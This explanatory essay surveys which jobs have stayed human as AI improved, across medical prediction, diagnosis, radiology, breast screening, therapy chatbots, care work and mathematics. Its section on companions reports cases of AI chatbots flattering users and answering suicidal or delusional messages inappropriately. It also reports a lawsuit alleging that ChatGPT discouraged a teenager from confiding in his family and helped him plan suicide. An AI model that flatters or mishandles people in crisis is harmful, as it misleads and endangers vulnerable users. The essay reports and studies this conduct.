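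The rule protects human authorship more than human jobs, because one editor may contribute enough to secure rights in parts of a book that would once have taken a writer a year. The rule also doesn't apply everywhere. A 1988 British act gives copyright in a computer-generated work to whoever made the arrangements for it, and in 2023 a Beijing court recognised a user's copyright in an image made with an AI generator.

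Live performance has held up best. Live Nation, the largest concert promoter, drew a record 151 million people to its events in 2024, more than a century after recordings first let people hear music without a musician in the room. Concerts also avoid the problem of labels, since the audience can see who is performing. But the performers don't always have to be there in person. Since 2022, crowds in London have paid to watch digital likenesses of ABBA perform with a live band, mostly singing songs the group recorded decades ago.

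## Medical judgment

Simple formulas were matching experts at medical and psychological prediction by the 1950s, long before machines caught up with people in creative work. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' forecasts about people, such as whether a prisoner would break parole, with forecasts from a formula. The formula did at least as well as the experts in all but one study, and the experts' win in that study rested on faulty statistics and should have counted as a tie.

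Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe a typical case from 1941, in which a researcher named Wittman scored schizophrenic patients on 30 items to predict how they would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90 per cent of the patients who went into remission, and the hospital's psychiatrists did so for 52 per cent. For patients who did not improve, the figures were 85 and 49 per cent. Many of the 30 items were themselves psychiatric impressions, so experts still had to observe the patients. The scale replaced them only in combining the observations into a forecast.

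Grove later pooled 136 studies comparing experts with formulas, on subjects from medical diagnosis to business failures. He counted one as clearly better only if the gap was about as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent correct. Formulas did clearly better in 64 studies, experts did clearly better in 8, and the other 64 were roughly level. In most studies the experts had all the information the formula used, and more. Training and experience made little difference, and the eight studies in which experts did better had nothing obvious in common.

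Part of the explanation is that people weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had judged from personality-test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments, and every formula was more accurate than the clinician it was modeled on.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself made the best argument for the expert. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84 per cent chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but the professor has just broken a leg and is in a hip cast. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. Patients have many such peculiarities, each too rare for a formula to include.

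Grove and Meehl answered that only disagreements between the expert and the formula affect which one scores higher, because when they agree, both are right or both are wrong. If they disagree on 20 of 100 yes-or-no predictions and the expert is right on 12 of those, the expert finishes four ahead. But in nearly all the studies the experts did no better than the formula, so they must have been wrong at least about half the time when they disagreed with it.

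This doesn't fully answer the broken-leg objection. Experts sometimes disagree with the formula because they have noticed something rare, and sometimes because they have weighed ordinary facts badly. An expert could be right about every broken leg and still be less accurate than the formula overall. Grove and Meehl conceded this, and knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement. They suggested that clinicians follow the formula and override it only for facts about as obvious as a leg in a cast. That leaves experts a real task, though a much smaller one than most clinicians had in mind.

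### Why the formulas stayed on the shelf

Four decades after Meehl's review, most practitioners still relied on their own judgment, even though Meehl had once estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. Grove and Meehl, who campaigned for formulas, suggested that the reasons were fear of unemployment, professional pride, a dislike of being beaten by machines and, above all, poor scientific training, but they did not measure any of these.

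Practitioners also complained that no formula existed for the decision in front of them. Grove and Meehl rightly dismissed this as irrelevant to which method was more accurate, but it matters a great deal for deployment. A formula predicts one outcome from facts that someone has already gathered. The clinician still has to interview the patient, decide what to predict, and act on the result. Formulas are more widely used where official guidelines tie a treatment to a score. For example, doctors now routinely calculate a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease before prescribing statins.

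Meehl's results held up for forty years, but anyone who inferred from them that formulas would soon displace clinicians would have been badly wrong.

### Language models and diagnosis

Diagnosis is harder to reduce to a formula because there are thousands of possible answers. The economists' 2003 task model listed diagnosis as work in which computers would help people but not replace them.

In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors written cases. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual references, and graders scored all the doctors' reasoning and answers. Access to GPT-4 hardly improved the doctors' scores, but GPT-4 alone scored much higher than either group.

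Two larger tests followed in 2025. Daniel McDuff and colleagues at Google used 302 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and counted how often the right diagnosis appeared in a list of ten. Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft adapted 304 cases from the same journal so that the doctor or the AI started with a short description, then asked questions and ordered tests before committing to a diagnosis.

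| Test | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, 2024 | 74% | 76% | about 90% |
| McDuff, 2025 | 44% (with internet search) | 52% | 59% |
| Nori, 2025 | 20% | not tested | 80%, or 86% with no limit on spending |

The Microsoft result overstates the model's advantage, because its 21 doctors were mostly generalists facing cases that the journal had chosen for their difficulty, and they could not look anything up or consult a colleague. The other two trials are fairer, and they repeat Grove and Meehl's finding with a far more capable model in place of the formula. Doctors using the model scored lower than the model alone, so they must have sometimes overruled it when they were wrong. In a second trial by Goh's group, on treatment decisions, 92 doctors gained about 6.5 points from using GPT-4, but that only brought them level with the model.

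Doctors can also make mistakes by trusting a model too much. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both the improved accuracy and the false reliance. The false reliance is a form of automation complacency, the tendency to check a machine less carefully the more reliable it seems.

A written case leaves out much of a doctor's work, because someone has already examined the patient and picked out the relevant facts. In a British experiment published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public a medical scenario and asked what might be wrong. Language models that received the full scenario named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. People who described the scenario to the same models in their own words did so less than 35 per cent of the time, no better than people without a model. Some of that gap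 comes from how the models were designed. Google's AMIE, a model trained to take a medical history, held typed consultations with actors playing patients, and specialist doctors rated it above 20 primary-care doctors on 30 of 32 measures. However, the typed format favoured AMIE over the doctors, and AMIE could not carry out physical examinations.

There is less evidence from real patients. A team from Harvard and Stanford gave a model and two experienced doctors the records of fewer than 80 emergency patients in Boston, as they stood when each patient arrived. The answers did not affect treatment. The model's diagnosis was right or very close in about two-thirds of cases, compared with about half for the doctors.

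A much bigger study, by the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health and OpenAI, did affect treatment. It covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi in 2025. Some clinicians had software that checked their notes in the background and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found that clinicians with the software made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say they felt better afterwards.

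The 2003 claim has therefore proved wrong for diagnosis from a written record, where models now do better than most doctors. The accompanying prediction that computers would make clinicians more productive fits the Nairobi results well. No trial on this scale has yet had a model care for real patients without a clinician.

### "Stop training radiologists"

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the opposite error. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people "should stop training radiologists now", because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Most retellings leave out his hedge, quoted in The New Republic, that "It might be 10 years". The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that neither of the two other AI researchers on stage objected.

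The advice was bad. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 per cent in ten years, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In May 2026 a recruitment site counted 7,469 open radiology posts, of which 1,470 had been vacant for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. It had risen by more than 48 per cent over the previous decade, or roughly 9 per cent after inflation, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. Official projections show employment growing by 5 per cent from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

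Forecasts like this can do harm. The New Republic's writer, a doctor who was a student in 2016, knew people who had chosen other careers because of them. Radiology training in the United States takes five or six years after medical school, so a shortage of recruits in 2016 would have caused a shortage of radiologists after 2021.

The forecast did better as a claim about capability. In 2017, a model called CheXNet beat a panel of radiologists at detecting pneumonia, and companies have since released models that outperform radiologists in benchmark tests for hundreds of conditions. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 700 radiology models, about three-quarters of all the medical AI devices it has cleared. But doing better on a list of separate findings falls short of Hinton's claim that deep learning would do better than radiologists. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey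 Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, Hinton admitted in 2025 that he had focused too narrowly on image analysis and overestimated the speed of change, but he still thought the direction was right.

### Why the job survived

Mousa gives several reasons, only one of which is purely about what machines can do. Most radiology models look for a single finding in a single kind of scan. A model might check a chest scan for lung nodules but not for a broken rib. About 60 per cent of the models cover stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of the scans American radiologists read. Accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points when a model is used in a hospital with different patients or equipment. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistook surgical staples for bleeding.

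This reason is well supported for the tools hospitals had bought by 2025, but it is also the most likely to stop being true. General-purpose models can look at any image and have improved fast. Researchers at India's Ashoka University assembled 50 very hard cases, of which GPT-5 got 30 per cent right in September 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 51 per cent right two months later. Both models, now more than a year old, scored far below qualified radiologists, who got 83 per cent, but Gemini 3 Pro beat trainees, who got 45 per cent.

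Another reason is that radiologists do more than read scans. They supervise examinations, advise other doctors, teach, and sometimes perform procedures. A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that reading took up 36 per cent of their time, though the sample is small and dated. One reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read scans. Jeff Chang, who founded a company that sells AI to radiologists, used to read 150 to 200 imaging studies in a night shift.

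The argument is also incomplete, even if the 36 per cent figure is right. If software did all the reading, a hospital could handle the same number of scans with about a third fewer radiologist hours. If radiologists' other duties grow in step with the number of scans, the hospital would need 56 per cent more scans to keep all its current radiologists busy.

Demand for imaging has grown by that much before. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27 per cent more productive with ordinary X-rays and 98 per cent more productive with CT scans within a year. Results came back sooner, so doctors ordered more scans. Imaging per insured American rose by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008, and Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs because of the change.

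It is much less certain that AI has had the same effect. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025, but the population was ageing, and by one estimate only 48 per cent of radiologists used AI in 2024. Growing demand clearly protected the job, whatever the cause of that growth. This protection is economic, and it would end if software could do the extra work as well.

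Rules also limit what software can do without a doctor. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Malpractice insurers often exclude diagnoses made by software alone, and one has a policy clause called an "Absolute AI Exclusion". The FDA does allow some software to work without a doctor, including IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. IDx-DR must reject any image too poor to judge, and its maker accepts liability for its mistakes when clinics use it as directed.

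No American hospital has been able to operate without these rules, so any estimate of how many jobs they protect is a guess. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks the number is large. *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, an AuntMinnie opinion article that disagrees with him, quotes him as saying, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment."

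The rules also partly reflect concerns about capability. Regulators require more of autonomous software because one hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. A long record of safe use would address that concern, but it would not settle who should be responsible for a missed cancer, which is a moral limit. Such limits can change, as when Utah began a pilot in January 2026 in which an AI system renews some routine prescriptions without a doctor.

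### Breast screening

Breast screening is the best test of whether AI can take over reading medical images, because many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. A programme can replace one of them with AI and still have a person look at each image.

An earlier attempt at automation had gone badly. The FDA approved software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998, and Medicare soon paid radiologists $7 extra for using it. By 2010 they used it on about 74 per cent of American mammograms. The software had done well in trials, but in a study of 430,000 mammograms from ordinary clinics, the clinics that adopted it did 20 per cent more biopsies and did not find more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

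The evidence for the newer software is stronger. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, two read those with high scores, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them. About 90 per cent of mammograms went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. In an early analysis of 80,033 women, screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 for double reading, and cut the radiologists' reading by 44 per cent.

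Finding more cancers is not always an improvement, since some would never have caused harm. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which are missed at screening and found before the next screening is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. To pass, the trial had to rule out a rate more than 20 per cent higher with AI. The plausible range ran from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so AI passed fairly narrowly, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers. The share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

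In MASAI, the AI also chose which mammograms got a second reader, so the trial did not test a simple swap of a radiologist for a machine. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, did test a swap, but without randomising anyone. Two radiologists and an AI read the same women's mammograms, and the researchers compared different pairings. One radiologist plus the AI found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4 per cent fewer women for further tests, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. The AI alone found almost as many cancers as the two radiologists, although radiologists still met to decide which of the flagged women to recall.

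Evidence from other programmes is similar but weaker. After part of Denmark adopted AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings and radiologists' reading workload fell by a third, but other things may have changed between the two periods. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies with 1.03 million screenings and found almost no difference in detection or recalls. The evidence that AI saves radiologists' time is therefore stronger than the evidence that it finds more cancer.

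*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work published up to 2025, concluded that nobody had yet produced evidence to justify removing both readers. It noted that the gain in detection came from one randomised trial of one AI system in one country. The savings also depend on starting with two readers. In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so the Swedish method would save little there.

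England launched a £10 million trial of AI-aided breast cancer screening on 23 November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Yesil (2026) explains in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* that the trial will test at 30 sites whether software can replace the second mammogram reader. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

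## Care and empathy

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist using Carl Rogers's method, in which the client does most of the talking. ELIZA looked for keywords in each sentence and turned part of the sentence into a reply. When a woman typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, it answered, "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". Berry (2023) recounts in *The Limits of Computation* that Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can keep a conversation going while appearing to know almost nothing about the world.

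Weizenbaum's secretary had watched the work for months and knew that ELIZA was only a program. After typing a few sentences to it, she asked Weizenbaum to leave the room. He told this story in 1967 and 1976, according to the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024). He concluded that a short time with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The story doesn't support so strong a conclusion, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary, without thinking the diary understands them.

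The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby saw an opportunity in ELIZA. He had worked at a state hospital where patients were lucky to see a therapist once a month, according to 99% Invisible's *The ELIZA Effect*. Supporters of computer therapy thought that it would be cheap and that patients might speak more freely to a machine. The Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program* describes fierce arguments over whether a machine should act as a therapist even if the alternative was no help at all.

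In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which Berry quotes in *Judging Computation* (2024), Weizenbaum accepted that computers could make psychiatric judgments and judicial decisions, and might even get them right. His moral objection was that they "ought not be given such tasks", because they would always decide on grounds that no human being should accept. He also argued that since nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". This second argument depends on what machines can do, so it would no longer hold if a machine became wise enough.

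### From "ought not" to "cannot"

Later forecasters were more likely to say that machines would not be able to do such work. In 2014 the Pew Research Center's *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* asked 1,896 experts whether AI and robots would displace more jobs than they created by 2025. Slightly more than half said no. Some of them argued that many jobs need human qualities such as empathy and would never be widely automated. Pew did not report how many gave this reason, and the experts had chosen to take part, so the survey doesn't show that most experts agreed. In 2019 the Topol Review, which the British government had commissioned to plan for new technology in the health service, listed empathy and compassion among the skills "that AI cannot replicate".

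Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, built a plan for the whole economy on this idea. His 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, which he wrote after treatment for lymphoma, sorted work by how much creativity and compassion it required. AI would do repetitive jobs by itself and give scientists and artists better tools. In jobs that required compassion but little creativity, AI would do the analysis while a person provided the warmth. People would work without AI in jobs that required both. Lee wrote in Quartz that AI "will never be able to replace compassionate jobs", and he expected many more social workers, carers and teachers.

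Lee also argued from preference, telling the writer Carmine Gallo that people "don't want robots to be teachers and nurses". By August 2026 he was emphasising trust. Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026) reports him saying that people would entrust their safety or their children only to another person. A chatbot that comforts patients better than a doctor does would refute the Topol Review, but not Lee's claim about trust.

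### Understanding a feeling and sharing it

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is recognising what someone feels and why, from affective empathy, which is feeling some of it too. Nobody has shown that any AI system feels anything, but a system can work out from a message that the writer is frightened and choose words that calm them.

Much of the work in caring jobs requires only cognitive empathy. A nurse has to notice that a patient is in pain, and a therapist has to recognise a pattern of bleak thoughts and help the client question it. Both can do this well at the end of a long shift, when they may feel little. Affective empathy is essential when a person wants someone else to be moved by their trouble, as a grieving friend might. Claims that care will stay human because machines have no feelings apply only to this second need.

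### Ratings of written replies

People who read replies without knowing their source usually find the AI's replies more empathetic than those written by humans. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies that compared chatbots with doctors, nurses and other health workers. AI scored significantly higher on empathy in 13 of them, and the two exceptions were both about skin conditions. In the pooled results from the 13 studies with usable figures, AI's advantage was equivalent to about two points on a ten-point scale.

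The best-known of these studies, from 2023, used 195 questions that people had asked doctors on a Reddit forum. Clinicians rated 45.1 per cent of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, compared with 4.6 per cent of the doctors', according to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*. The doctors were volunteers writing to strangers, so the result is weak evidence of how they treat their own patients. The length of the answers may also affect the ratings. In a study of plastic surgery questions, ChatGPT's full answers scored higher than the staff's, but its brief answers were not clearly better.

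Howcroft and colleagues judged six of the 15 studies to be at serious risk of bias, and only one of the 15 used an established empathy scale. The raters rated only text, without tone of voice or touch, and were not the patients who had asked the questions.

A fairer comparison is between AI and people trained to comfort others. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) ran four experiments with 556 participants, two of which compared GPT-4 with volunteers from a Toronto crisis line. In the larger of the two, participants rated the AI's replies 4.08 out of 5 for compassion and the volunteers' replies 3.47. They preferred the AI's reply 74 per cent of the time when they didn't know who had written it, and 62 per cent when they did. The AI's lead was larger for sad experiences than for happy ones. However,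 only five volunteers wrote replies, and they were used to helping people by telephone, where they could ask questions and hear distress in the caller's voice.

### What the label costs

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, separated the effect of an answer's words from the effect of being told who wrote it. They took 65 questions from the 2023 study and showed each of 1,454 Americans one question with one answer. They told some participants the truth about who had written the answer and told others the opposite. The table shows participants' average empathy ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

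| Actual author | Presented as a doctor's | Presented as a chatbot's |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Doctor | 2.58 | 2.33 |

The chatbot's answers scored 0.35 points lower when they were labelled as a chatbot's, but they scored about a full point higher than the doctors' answers when both had the same label, whichever it was. They still scored higher when both were correctly labelled, by 3.30 to 2.58. Trust followed the same pattern. Research assistants who didn't know the source found more reassurance in the chatbot's answers and thought the doctors' seemed much more rushed.

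The size of the label effect is less certain. The researchers recruited 2,484 people and excluded those who failed checks, including anyone who misremembered the supposed author. Of those left, 978 had been told that a doctor wrote what they read, and only 476 that a chatbot did. If the checks removed different kinds of people from the two groups, the comparison between labels could be biased.

People may care more about where sympathy comes from when it is meant for them. In nine studies published in 2025, Matan Rubin and colleagues gave 6,282 people AI-written replies about their own emotional situations, and attributed the replies either to a person or to an AI. The recipients felt more supported when they believed a person had written to them. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care rather than understanding, which fits the distinction between understanding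 a feeling and sharing it. Participants who wanted emotional engagement also tended to choose a person over an AI. These studies are the best evidence that people prefer human empathy.

### Trials of therapy chatbots

In March 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published the first randomised trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot, Therabot. The 210 adults in the trial had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them the chatbot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. On a 27-point depression scale, depressed participants' scores fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points without it. Users also rated their bond with the program about as highly as patients in other studies had rated theirs with a therapist.

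Comparing a treatment with a waiting list tends to exaggerate its benefit, because people often improve when they receive any kind of attention. Staff also monitored the conversations and could step in if someone was in danger. The trial therefore supports Colby's hope that a machine could be better than no help, but it doesn't show that a machine matches a therapist or that an unsupervised chatbot is safe.

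Good trial results have not guaranteed commercial success either. Woebot, an earlier chatbot that used prewritten replies, reduced depression more than an e-book did in a two-week trial with 70 students in 2017. According to 99% Invisible, it gained 50,000 users within five days of its launch. Its maker closed the app in June 2025, and its founder blamed the cost and difficulty of getting regulatory approval. Wysa, another therapy app, has had more success with health services. Howcroft and colleagues report its maker's claim that more than 117,000 patients have used it through 31 British talking-therapy services.

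Many people instead use general chatbots, which were not designed as therapists. In 2025, Jared Moore and colleagues tested several with messages that included delusions and hints of suicidal intent. The chatbots answered inappropriately about a fifth of the time, whereas human therapists answered appropriately in 93 per cent of cases. Those models, and therefore the exact failure rate, are now out of date. The study still shows why average compassion ratings are a poor guide to safety, since a therapist's most important task may come in one conversation out of hundreds.

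### Companions, flattery and lawsuits

In a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers by the charity Common Sense Media, 72 per cent had tried an AI companion and 52 per cent used one regularly. A third had used one for social interaction or relationships, including friendship and emotional support. Another survey that year, by Ryan McBain and colleagues, found that about 13 per cent of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous.

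These conversations are a small part of chatbot use. OpenAI found in 2025 that 1.9 per cent of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection. But in October 2025 it estimated that 0.15 per cent of its 800 million weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

In experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. But in a longer study in 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, and those who chose to use it most ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers did not control how long anyone spent with the chatbot, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use rather than the reverse.

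Flattery is a more direct problem, because it resembles the validation of feelings that partly explains chatbots' high ratings for empathy. Someone who has treated a friend badly may need to hear that they were wrong. Myra Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In their experiments, participants who received flattering advice became less willing to make up after a quarrel, yet trusted the advice more. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it was too flattering, and said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback.

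Several families have blamed chatbots for deaths. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a character on the companion app Character.AI. His mother sued the company and Google, and in January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle her case and several others. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged their son from confiding in his family and helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped allowing under-18s to have open-ended conversations with its characters.

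Lawsuits over chatbots raise a problem that Weizenbaum described in 1972, when he warned that nobody would be responsible any longer for "what the machine says". A therapist who encouraged a child to keep suicidal thoughts secret could lose their licence, but with a chatbot, families have had to ask the courts to decide who is responsible. The lawsuits cannot show how often chatbots cause harm, or how many people they have helped through a crisis.

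### Lifting, washing and child care

Physical care has changed much less. Washing a frail person means handling a soft, easily hurt body that may move unexpectedly, usually in a small bathroom not designed for robots. A robot's mistakes are also harder to correct than a chatbot's clumsy reply, because dropping someone may break their hip.

Japan has tried hardest to automate this work. In 2015 the research institute Riken showed Robear, a robot with a bear's face that could lift a person from a bed into a wheelchair, but it never went on sale. In early 2025 researchers at Waseda University demonstrated AIREC, a 150-kilogram humanoid that could roll a person onto their side, which carers do to change nappies and prevent bedsores. The researchers did not expect it to be ready for care homes until about 2030, and expected it to cost at least $67,000. Lee, who is otherwise optimistic about AI,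 said in August 2026 that robots were still far less capable than AI models.

Care homes mostly buy robots that monitor residents or help staff with part of a task. The anthropologist James Wright studied a Japanese care home that was trying out several robots and found that they often made more work for staff, who had to move, clean and supervise them. A survey by Yong Suk Lee and colleagues, however, found that Japanese care homes that adopted robots tended to employ more people and keep them longer, and that their staff spent more time on tasks that need human contact. The homes chose whether to buy robots, so some of these differences may exist because better-run homes were more likely to buy them. In American hospitals, a robot called Moxi fetches medicines and supplies, while nurses handle the patients.

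Robots can also provide company, though it is not always clear what their robotic features add. In an Australian trial of 415 people with dementia, Wendy Moyle and colleagues gave some participants Paro, a robotic seal that moves and responds to touch, and others the same seal with its robotic features switched off. Participants looked at and talked to the working seal more, but it did little more than the switched-off one to improve their mood or calm their agitation.

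The number of home health and personal care aides in the United States rose from about 3.2 million in 2019 to about 4 million in 2024. Government forecasters expect it to grow by another 17 per cent by 2034, largely because the population is ageing. Lee was right that caring jobs would multiply, but they remain badly paid, with a median of about $34,900 a year in 2024. The forecasters expect child care jobs to fall by 3 per cent, though no robot on the market can look after a toddler alone. Employment can therefore fall in a job that machines cannot do, just as it grew in radiology while machines improved.

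### Laws that reserve therapy for people

In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists there may still use AI for paperwork and, with the client's consent, for some other support. Nevada had passed a similar law two months earlier that forbids companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots if they disclose that they are not human and protect users' data. New York and California require companion chatbots to have procedures for responding to suicidal users.

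Illinois officials said the ban would protect patients from unqualified products and protect the jobs of the state's therapists. Neither reason is Weizenbaum's moral argument. The first would weaken if chatbots did well against human therapists in large trials, but the second would apply however good chatbots became. The ban also protects the profession more securely than it protects the task, because it covers only services presented as therapy. Someone in Chicago can still tell a general chatbot about their depression every night.

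The Topol Review claimed that AI could not replicate empathy, but readers often prefer AI's written replies to those from people, even when they know which are which. Lee's prediction of "never" was also wrong for some of the comfort and advice that he expected only people to give. His later claim about trust is too broad, since millions of people already confide in chatbots, though few have had the chance to leave a child or a frail parent with a machine. Machines cannot yet do that work, which is enough to keep it human for now. People also want someone who shares their feelings, and better replies alone will not change that.

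## Choosing problems and judging results in research and software

Programmers and mathematicians have changed their predictions about which tasks will stay human as machines have improved. They first expected people to keep writing programs and proving theorems, then to check that work once machines did much of it. They now predict that people will supply "taste", the judgment of which problems and experiments are worth the effort.

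### Programs and theorems

In a lecture at Cambridge in 1928, the mathematician G.H. Hardy said that no mechanical set of rules could solve every mathematical problem. He thought this fortunate, since otherwise "our activities as mathematicians would come to an end". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such set of rules exists. But people cannot solve every problem either, so the proof gave no reason to think that machines couldn't do mathematicians' jobs.

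Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, took the threat more seriously. In an essay published in 2000, he asked whether mathematics would still exist in 2099. He thought computers might prove theorems better than people by then, leaving mathematicians to learn how to use the machines and find applications for them. In 2023 another Fields medallist, Terence Tao, expected that the AI of 2026, properly used, would be "a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research". He was right about the date, though "co-author" now seems an understatement.

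In 1960 Herbert Simon thought it "far more likely that the programming occupation will become extinct" than that it would become all-powerful, because computers would learn to program themselves. Instead, the occupation grew. In 1986 Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, wrote that the hard part of software was specifying, designing and testing it, and that no single new tool would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade.

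In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. He added that programmers would still have to decide what to build and how to design it, until AI took over those tasks too. His dates were too early for the industry as a whole. But the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reported in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (May 2026) that the vast majority of people he met at leading laboratories and around Silicon Valley coded entirely through AI, though they are hardly typical programmers.

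The claim that people would do the checking held up for even less time. In June 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described a partnership in which AI generates and people verify. Eleven months later, Clark noted that people increasingly had AI write the tests and check the code as well.

The claim about taste is older than computers. Henri Poincaré wrote in 1908 that mathematical invention consists of choosing the few useful combinations of ideas from among many useless ones. In July 2025 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, said that coming up with a good conjecture was harder than proving one. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Fortune in July 2026 that knowing what to ask might keep people in mathematics.

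Tom Brown, another Anthropic co-founder, said that models could become "once-in-a-generation scientists" in key fields over the next 12 months, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). His forecast cannot be checked until about September 2027.

### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the important zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, all lie on a single line. If he was right, a standard formula for counting primes is never far wrong. The formula gives about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that this is within about 1.1 million of the true count.

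In August 2026 an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed. However, it coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half and improved a bound in a related problem from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Scientific American wrote that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*.

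On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that just before the announcement, the forecast on Metaculus was still 2035, down from the 2040s in July. Many forecasters there rarely update their numbers, so they probably expected a proof somewhat sooner. Anthropic's statement may still be right as worded, because it concerned the August techniques, and Alpöge's timeline of the proof begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October.

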